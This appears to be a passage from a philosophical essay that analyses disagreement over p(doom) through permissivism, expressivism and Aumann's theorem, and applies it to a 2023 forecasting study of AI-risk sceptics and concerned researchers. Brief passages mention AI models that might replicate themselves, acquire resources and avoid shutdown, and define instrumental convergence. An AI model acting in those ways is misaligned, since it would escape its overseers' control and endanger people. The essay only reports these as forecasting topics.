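Greco and Hedden defend uniqueness in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016) by asking why people call each other rational. They think we do it partly to decide whose opinions to adopt and partly to plan what to believe in situations we might face. Suppose a minister learns that the pessimist and the optimist are both perfectly rational and have all the evidence she would want. If permissivism is true, she still can't tell from this whether to adopt 0.20 or 0.001. A permissivist can accept this and say that the minister will have to use her own standards, but then calling someone rational is less useful than it seemed.

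Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, defends permissivism about credences against an objection by Ginger Schultheis. Roughly, if you aren't sure where the range of permissible credences ends, a credence near the edge might be irrational, while one in the middle is safe. It then seems foolish to choose a credence near the edge, so the range shrinks. Bradley thinks that permissivists can resist this, and that the dispute depends on whether people should be certain that their credences are rational. The objection matters for p(doom) because it would rule out extreme credences, such as Yampolskiy's, first.

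In a draft chapter, *The Case for Epistemic Options*, Jackson (2026) defends a stronger kind of permissivism, on which one person can have several rational options at once. In one example, you are deciding whether to invest in a startup. It has a strong team and is growing fast, but the market is crowded, some of the figures may be inflated, and advisers you trust disagree. Jackson thinks you could rationally believe it will succeed, believe it will fail, or withhold judgment. She expects such options to be common when the evidence is complex and of several kinds, and she gives the future of AI as an example. She also argues that several explanations of the same evidence can be equally good, and that it can then be rational to adopt any of them.

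Jackson's options are belief, disbelief and withholding, so her argument isn't directly about credences. It might cover the pessimist and the optimist if we use the Lockean threshold of 0.95, on which the optimist believes that there will be no catastrophe and the pessimist has no outright belief. Jackson allows cases where the rational options are belief and withholding, and Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) also defend such cases in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. As Jackson explains their view, a person may sometimes choose either to risk being wrong by believing or to play safe by suspending judgment. But the pessimist isn't simply playing safe, since her figure is 200 times the optimist's and she may have thought about the question just as hard.

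*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that uniqueness is a claim about every case, so permissivists need only one permissive case to refute it. But refuting uniqueness wouldn't show that the evidence about AI is permissive.

### Which choice settles faultlessness

Whether there are facts about probability is a separate question from whether the same evidence allows more than one credence. The table shows each combination of answers, assuming that the pessimist and the optimist have the same evidence. Realism here is the view that the evidence supports, to one particular degree, the claim that a catastrophe will happen, and that a credence is a belief about that degree.

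| | Uniqueness | Permissivism |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | There is no probability fact to get wrong, but at least one of them has an irrational credence. | There is no probability fact to get wrong, and both credences may be rational. |
| Realism about evidential probability | At least one of them has a false belief about the probability and an irrational credence. | At least one of them has a false belief about the probability, but both credences may be rational. |

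Realism is compatible with permissivism because a person can rationally miss the degree of belief that the evidence supports if it is very hard to work out. Similarly, two surveyors with the same poor instruments might give different heights for a hill without either being careless.

Whether anyone has a false belief about the probability depends on whether expressivism or realism is true. Whether anyone has to be irrational depends instead on whether uniqueness or permissivism is true. Even if expressivism is true, the pessimist and the optimist can't both be rational under uniqueness, and even if realism is true, they can both be rational under permissivism. The disagreement can be entirely faultless only if expressivism and permissivism are both true (the top right-hand cell), and only if we don't count inaccuracy about the outcome as a fault.

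According to Greco, in *Is Epistemology Autonomous?*, many philosophers, especially expressivists, think that a theory of what moral language means doesn't settle which moral views to hold. Similarly, a theory of what "20%" means needn't settle which credences are rational. Meaning and rationality may not be completely separate questions, since Greco and Hedden argue for uniqueness from what people use the word "rational" for. But they need that argument, because uniqueness doesn't follow from expressivism or realism alone.

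Schoenfield suggests in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* that on some views the dispute over permissivism is close to merely verbal, which is a reason for some caution about the table. A believer in uniqueness might call a credence irrational when a permissivist would call it rational but unlikely to be accurate. If they would give forecasters the same advice, it may not matter much which of them uses the word "rational" correctly.

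### Why a gap might last

The table assumes shared evidence. If the pessimist and the optimist have different evidence, uniqueness allows both credences to be rational, as in the case of the lieutenant and the detective. But *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the mathematician Robert Aumann, shows that under certain conditions they cannot go on disagreeing, even if they keep their evidence to themselves.

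Suppose two people start with the same prior, the credences they held before either had any relevant evidence. Each then learns different things and revises her credences by Bayes' theorem. Aumann proved that if their new credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Neither has to know what evidence the other has, but each must know how the other reasons. The theorem also treats their shared prior and the range of things each might have learnt as common knowledge.

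We can prove it for the pessimist and the optimist by supposing that their credences of 0.20 and 0.001 are common knowledge. Let E be everything that is common knowledge between them. E leaves open several possibilities about the pessimist's evidence, but her credence is 0.20 in all of them, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The prior probability of a catastrophe given E is an average over those possibilities, so it must also be 0.20. The same reasoning about the optimist's evidence shows that this probability must be 0.001. But they share a prior, which can't give a catastrophe two different probabilities given E.

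The pessimist and the optimist can close the gap by telling each other nothing but their percentages. Suppose both started at 0.05, then she saw evidence that raised her credence to 0.20 and he saw evidence that lowered his to 0.001. If they know they started in the same place, each can work out from the other's number how strong the other's evidence must be. If the two pieces of evidence are also independent, given whether a catastrophe is coming, both should now move to about 0.005. This is much closer to his figure than to hers because his evidence was much stronger.

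Pessimists and optimists often tell each other their p(doom) figures and still disagree. If Aumann's theorem is true, at least one of its conditions must fail for them. They may have started with different priors, their credences may not be common knowledge, or at least one of them may not be perfectly rational.

If uniqueness is true, there is only one rational credence for every body of evidence, including none at all, so rational people all have the same prior. It follows that if people's credences are common knowledge and still differ, someone has made a mistake, even if they have seen different evidence. Permissivists can reject this conclusion, as can de Finetti, who would expect people to have different priors.

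Publishing a p(doom) is not enough to make a credence common knowledge. The optimist may have read the pessimist's figure and suspect that she exaggerates to get attention. Even if he believes her, she may not know that he does. Two survey respondents who have never heard of each other lack common knowledge of their credences, so the gap between their figures is no evidence that either has made a mistake.

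Imperfect rationality is surely common, and a disagreement can last merely because one person suspects it in the other. If the optimist thinks the pessimist counts evidence twice, he will give her figure less weight than he would if he thought she was rational. Her reasoning could in fact be flawless, and the gap would then last because of his mistaken suspicion. If he had good grounds for it, perhaps neither would be at fault. The theorem shows that something prevents them from agreeing, but we have to investigate to find out what it is.

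### Saying "I might be wrong" and "you are wrong"

People in the AI debate often admit that they might be wrong and tell others that they are wrong. An expressivist has to explain what these people mean if there is no probability fact to be wrong about. Expressivists about morality face the same problem. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor gives the example of Ava, who believes that eating meat is wrong but admits that she might be mistaken.

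According to Beddor, Blackburn explains Ava's doubt as a worry about her own defects. She admires qualities such as being informed, mature and imaginative, and knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. When she says she might be mistaken, she is doubting whether she would still hold her view if she improved in these ways.

Andy Egan objects that people can worry about more than this. Ava could coherently say that her belief might be mistaken even if it survived every improvement. On Blackburn's account, this seems to mean that a belief that survives every improvement might not survive every improvement, which is incoherent. Blackburn has replied that replacing a false belief with a true one would itself be an improvement, so a belief that survived them all couldn't be false. Beddor thinks this reply makes the account circular, because it explains the possibility of moral error in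 terms of improvements that include removing moral error.

In Beddor's own account, "I might be mistaken" expresses some credence in the opposite of what the speaker believes. For example, Ava believes that eating meat is wrong, but she isn't certain of it. She can also have some credence that it isn't wrong, supposing that her belief would survive every improvement, so Egan's sentence makes sense. Beddor then has to explain how an expressivist can account for someone being, say, 80% confident that eating meat is wrong. This is difficult in ethics, but an AI catastrophe is an event, and expressivists about probability already think that people have credences about events.

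The account works well when a forecaster predicts what will happen. The optimist can say, "There won't be a catastrophe, but I might be mistaken", because his credence in one is 0.001. Yampolskiy can say the same about his prediction of doom if 99.99 per cent is his real credence, but someone with a credence of exactly 1 could not.

Beddor's account works less well when the pessimist says, "I put it at 20%, but that figure might be wrong." Her figure already implies that there might be no catastrophe, so she must mean something else. The account implies that she is expressing some credence that the chance is *not* 20%. But an expressivist thinks that "the chance is not 20%" expresses a credence other than 0.20, and it is unclear what it would mean to be partly confident of that.

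One solution is to find an ordinary proposition that she is unsure about. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that current methods for overseeing AI will work on superhuman systems. Her credence in a catastrophe is 0.05 if they will and 0.35 if they won't, which averages to 0.20. When she says that her figure might be wrong, she could mean that learning about the methods would change it a lot. Another forecaster might also say 20% but not expect to learn anything that would change the figure much. This is a real difference between them, and it doesn't depend on a fact about the probability.

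She could also mean, as Blackburn suggests, that her 20% might not survive better thinking. We would have to hold her evidence fixed, because full information about the future would move her to 0 or 1 and make her figure wrong by definition. Egan's worry then becomes whether a credence of 0.20 could be mistaken even if it survived the best possible thinking about her evidence. A realist can say it could, if even the best thinking might miss the degree that her evidence supports. De Finetti would say that she could then be mistaken only about whether the catastrophe happens. This seems easier to accept about a p(doom) than about the morality of eating meat, since a p(doom) still leaves an outcome to be wrong about.

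The charge "you are wrong" is harder to interpret. If the pessimist says it to the optimist and means only that the chance isn't 0.1%, she is expressing a rejection of his credence that her own credence of 0.20 already required, so she tells him nothing new if he knows her figure. As we saw with the rewritten version of Kölbel's proof, anyone with a different credence could say the same to either of them.

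Even this minimal charge of fault can be useful. Kölbel describes an argument by Huw Price about a community whose members don't take conflicting assertions as a sign that anyone is mistaken. They would have little motive to argue, so they would miss the chance to learn each other's reasons and catch each other's errors. Price thinks such a community would soon start treating disagreement as a sign of error. Kölbel agrees that argument is valuable but thinks it makes sense to exempt some topics, such as whether ice cream is delicious. AI risk is a poor candidate for exemption because people who disagree about it usually have evidence that would be useful to each other.

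We can tell whether a charge goes beyond the accuser's own credence by asking whether she would withdraw it if her credence changed. If the pessimist's credence fell to 0.001, she would no longer tell the optimist that his figure was wrong. But if she had told him that his credences about superhuman AI committed him to at least 0.025, she would have no reason to take that back. The optimist's complaint that she counted one safety test twice also goes beyond his own credence, since someone who shared her 20% credence in a catastrophe could make the same complaint.

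## Applying the tests to a recorded dispute between forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median forecast was 20 per cent in one half of the group and 0.12 per cent in the other, so their dispute closely resembles the one between the pessimist and the optimist. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) records the participants' forecasts, their reasons and what they thought would change their minds.

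### How the study worked

The study followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with records of accurate forecasting) failed to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Some commentators suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

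For the new study, the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of them, and the researchers expected each to give a figure above 10 per cent. Because of this selection, the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts usually are.

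Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either annual global GDP stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80 per cent of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022.

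The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists.

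| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, so even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Its size depends on the measure. The gap between the medians fell by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the concerned median still implied odds of a catastrophe about 208 times those implied by the sceptical median, down from 333 times at the start.

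The participants seem to have understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues say a deeper understanding might take longer, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of a catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

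The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the one for which this question had the median effect was Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms).

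| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe now | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the two chances of a yes into a single figure of about 22 per cent, and calculated that the answer should reduce the gap to 21.48 points. That is about 5 per cent of the disagreement. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. The researchers' percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

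Yael wouldn't expect even this much convergence. By her own estimates, her figure after the answer will average (0.315 × 30.5) + (0.685 × 19.4), which is the 22.9 per cent she started with. The same holds for any coherent person, since someone who expects evidence to lower her credence on average should lower it now. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects her figure to fall to about 21.1 per cent on average, which means they disagree in advance about whether the evidence will bring them closer.

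The answers to other questions would probably push the groups further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their own p(doom) had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's p(doom) would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The question that mattered most to the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group would treat a change of mind by people it trusts as a sign that something important had happened, but would mostly ignore one by people it doesn't trust.

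### The results of the six checks

| Check | Result | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | Yes, by a shared written definition | Whether everyone applied it in the same way |
| Meaning of the numbers | Participants gave their own probabilities | Whether they also meant to describe what some body of evidence supports |
| Non-cotenability | Every sceptic's final figure conflicts with every concerned participant's | How exact the credences were |
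| Clash of attitude | Not established | How much risk each person would accept, and which policies they wanted |
| Accuracy | In every such pair, one must turn out less accurate | Which one |
| Fault | Not established for the main forecasts | Whether the groups had the same evidence and the same priors |

### The same event and its neighbours

Because the forecasters shared a definition, the first check is easier to settle here than in most public arguments about p(doom). At least one participant applied the definition and lowered their figure after deciding that an AI takeover was more likely than an existential catastrophe as defined, though they may have been just as worried as before.

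The groups also disagreed about outcomes less extreme than extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance. Their dispute was therefore about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

They came much closer on a wider set of outcomes and a longer period. The researchers asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives the median probability that one of them would happen in each period. (Medians for separate questions needn't add up to 100 per cent.)

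| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of outcomes, it was 4.6 times as high by the same date and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years (40 per cent against 30). How much the same people disagree can therefore depend heavily on the event and period in question. Their near agreement over a thousand years doesn't make their disagreement about existential catastrophe by 2100 less real. It may also hide differences, since one group could be thinking mainly of extinction and the other of miserable lives.

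The result is less tidy when each forecast is split into the chance that powerful AI arrives and the danger if it does. Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with medians of 88 per cent for the concerned and 90 per cent for the sceptics. If the risk of catastrophe without powerful AI is negligible, the median forecasts imply that the risk with it is about 0.20 ÷ 0.88, or 23 per cent, for the concerned and 0.0012 ÷ 0.90, or 0.13 per cent, for the sceptics. The groups therefore look like Ruth and Owen, who agreed that superhuman AI would probably arrive but disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

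But powerful AI here meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. Many sceptics thought that the remaining tasks would matter a great deal, and that machines would take much longer to master physical work. When the researchers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. If "arrival" means this displacement, the groups are more like Priya and Daniel, who disagreed about whether it would happen by 2100. The two groups probably disagree about both arrival and danger, and the medians can't show how much each contributes.

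The speed of AI progress in the next few years probably explains little of the gap. The institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median of 10 per cent for mass deaths from AI by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it is slow. Suppose two people accept both figures and ignore intermediate speeds, but one gives rapid progress a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Their overall figures will be 8.4 and 3.6 per cent. However much they disagreed about speed, one overall figure could be at most five times the other. The panel was forecasting a milder event than the 2023 groups were, and its medians don't show the spread of opinion, but five is still far below the factor of 167 between those groups.

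### Their own probabilities

When asking for conditional forecasts, the researchers wrote, "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" The natural way to answer is to give one's own credence. Nobody asked the participants whether they thought the other group's figures were *false*, so the record can't help us decide between contextualism, relativism and expressivism. The remaining checks apply to the credences themselves, so they don't require that decision.

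At the end of the project, the highest figure among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4 per cent. All 121 pairs therefore disagree by the test of non-cotenability, although the closest pair is borderline if their credences were inexact. One participant described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and others said much the same. But a credence would have to be extremely rough to cover both 0.12 and 20 per cent.

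A group's median isn't anybody's attitude, so the disagreements are between individuals. Many are between members of the same group, which the group labels make easy to miss. The highest figure among the sceptics was 20,000 times the lowest. The most worried sceptic's figure was much closer, in both difference and ratio, to that of the least worried member of the concerned group than to that of the least worried sceptic.

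### What the two groups wanted

Some sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. The groups' median estimates for a disaster of that size were 1 and 32 per cent. If everyone had shared that view, the two groups would have supported the same response.

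We can't assume everyone did. The median sceptic's figure for an existential catastrophe was 0.12 per cent, well below the 1 per cent that one of them called high. The report also gives no figures for how much risk each participant would tolerate for the benefits of AI, so we can't tell which of them were in Leila and Greg's position.

By Stevenson's definition, the participants might still have disagreed in attitude about what the others should believe. Some of them surely wanted to change their opponents' minds, and the moderators had to step in a few times when the discussion became combative. But the researchers paid people to engage with the other side, so a participant could have argued for 80 hours out of curiosity or for the money, without wanting to change anyone else's credence.

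### Accuracy so far

These forecasts would be harder to score than the pessimist's and the optimist's, because the study counted a fall in population below one million as a collapse only if it lasted a million years. If the population fell that low in 2090, survivors in 2101 couldn't yet tell which forecast had been closer.

Forecasts of nearer events might show which side reasons better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts of the tournament's 169 participants with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. If one of those groups is better at judging the long-run risk, its overall short-run record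 doesn't show it. Comparing groups also can't show whether the more accurate individuals within each group gave higher or lower estimates of risk.

Many of the questions had little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons among their topics. The experts seem to have done better on AI progress. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, domain experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for superforecasters.

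Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters from this tournament, so the result is some evidence that they underestimate how fast AI will improve. Their median date of 2450 may therefore be too late. The result matters less for their forecast of powerful AI by 2100, which was already 90 per cent. Being right about how quickly AI will improve also doesn't guarantee being right about whether it will kill people.

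Short-term forecasts don't help where the two sides expect the same things. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) brought together contributors to two widely read accounts of the future of AI. "AI 2027" predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while "AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual improvements like those that followed earlier inventions.

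Yet Kapoor and his co-authors agree that AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. They also agree that, unless strong artificial general intelligence arrives first, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If both predictions come true, that won't support one side over the other. The article may make the two sides look closer than separate forecasts would, because its authors wrote it together and were looking for points of agreement. But it supports the 2023 study's finding that people can expect much the same from the next few years and still disagree about what will follow.

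### Evidence, priors and fault

Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen forecasts, about 2 per cent of the total, because they were incoherent. Other conditional forecasts were unstable. In one question, AI systems kill people in two separate disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 37 per cent if this happened. When asked again and given about an hour, the median was 17 per cent. On the first estimate the disasters were a reason to worry more, and on the second they were a reason to worry less. This is a good reason to distrust the conditional forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone's main forecast was irrational.

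A participant called Teshi noticed a difference in method that could reveal incoherence. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires four steps, each with a probability of 0.2 given the ones before. The sceptic's p(doom) is then 0.2 to the power 4, or 0.16 per cent. Now suppose a concerned participant thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with a probability of 0.93 given the ones before. The chance of survival is then about 0.80, so their p(doom) is about 20 per cent.

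If the two lists describe the same event, a coherent person must get the same probability from both. To keep 0.16 per cent, the sceptic has to give each of the three requirements for survival a probability of about 0.9995. To keep 20 per cent, the concerned participant has to give each of the four steps to extinction a probability of about two thirds. Anyone who finds these numbers unbelievable has a reason to reconsider, whatever the other side thinks. The report doesn't say whether any participants compared the two lists in this way.

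Whether either group mishandled its evidence depends partly on what evidence it had. The study makes ignorance of the main arguments an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, but eight weeks of discussion don't give people the same evidence. The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that the disagreement isn't due to "differences in access to information", because so much exposure to new information and opposing views would otherwise have moved people further. Yet many of the concerned participants had a background in AI safety research, while the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with specialists. One concerned participant thought that existing methods might be combined to produce superintelligence, but declined to say more "in a relatively public setting". The sceptics couldn't weigh any evidence or argument this person held back.

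Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement outside the 2023 study than within it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their reactions to its arguments. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This correlation could arise because people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. The sceptics in the 2023 study had read about it, and two of them listed instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments, but as a group they barely changed their forecasts.

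The groups may also have had different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues say they did, and that online discussion gave participants little new evidence about what would happen with AI. But this is the researchers' interpretation. They didn't ask participants what probability they would have given before learning anything about AI, and probably no one could have answered.

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups knew both facts, so access to them can't explain the difference. They disagreed about which was the better guide to an unprecedented event. If uniqueness is true, at least one group gave these facts the wrong weight, but if permissivism is true, perhaps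 neither did. Aumann's theorem doesn't show that either group made a mistake, since different priors would be enough to explain why they still disagreed after exchanging forecasts for two months.
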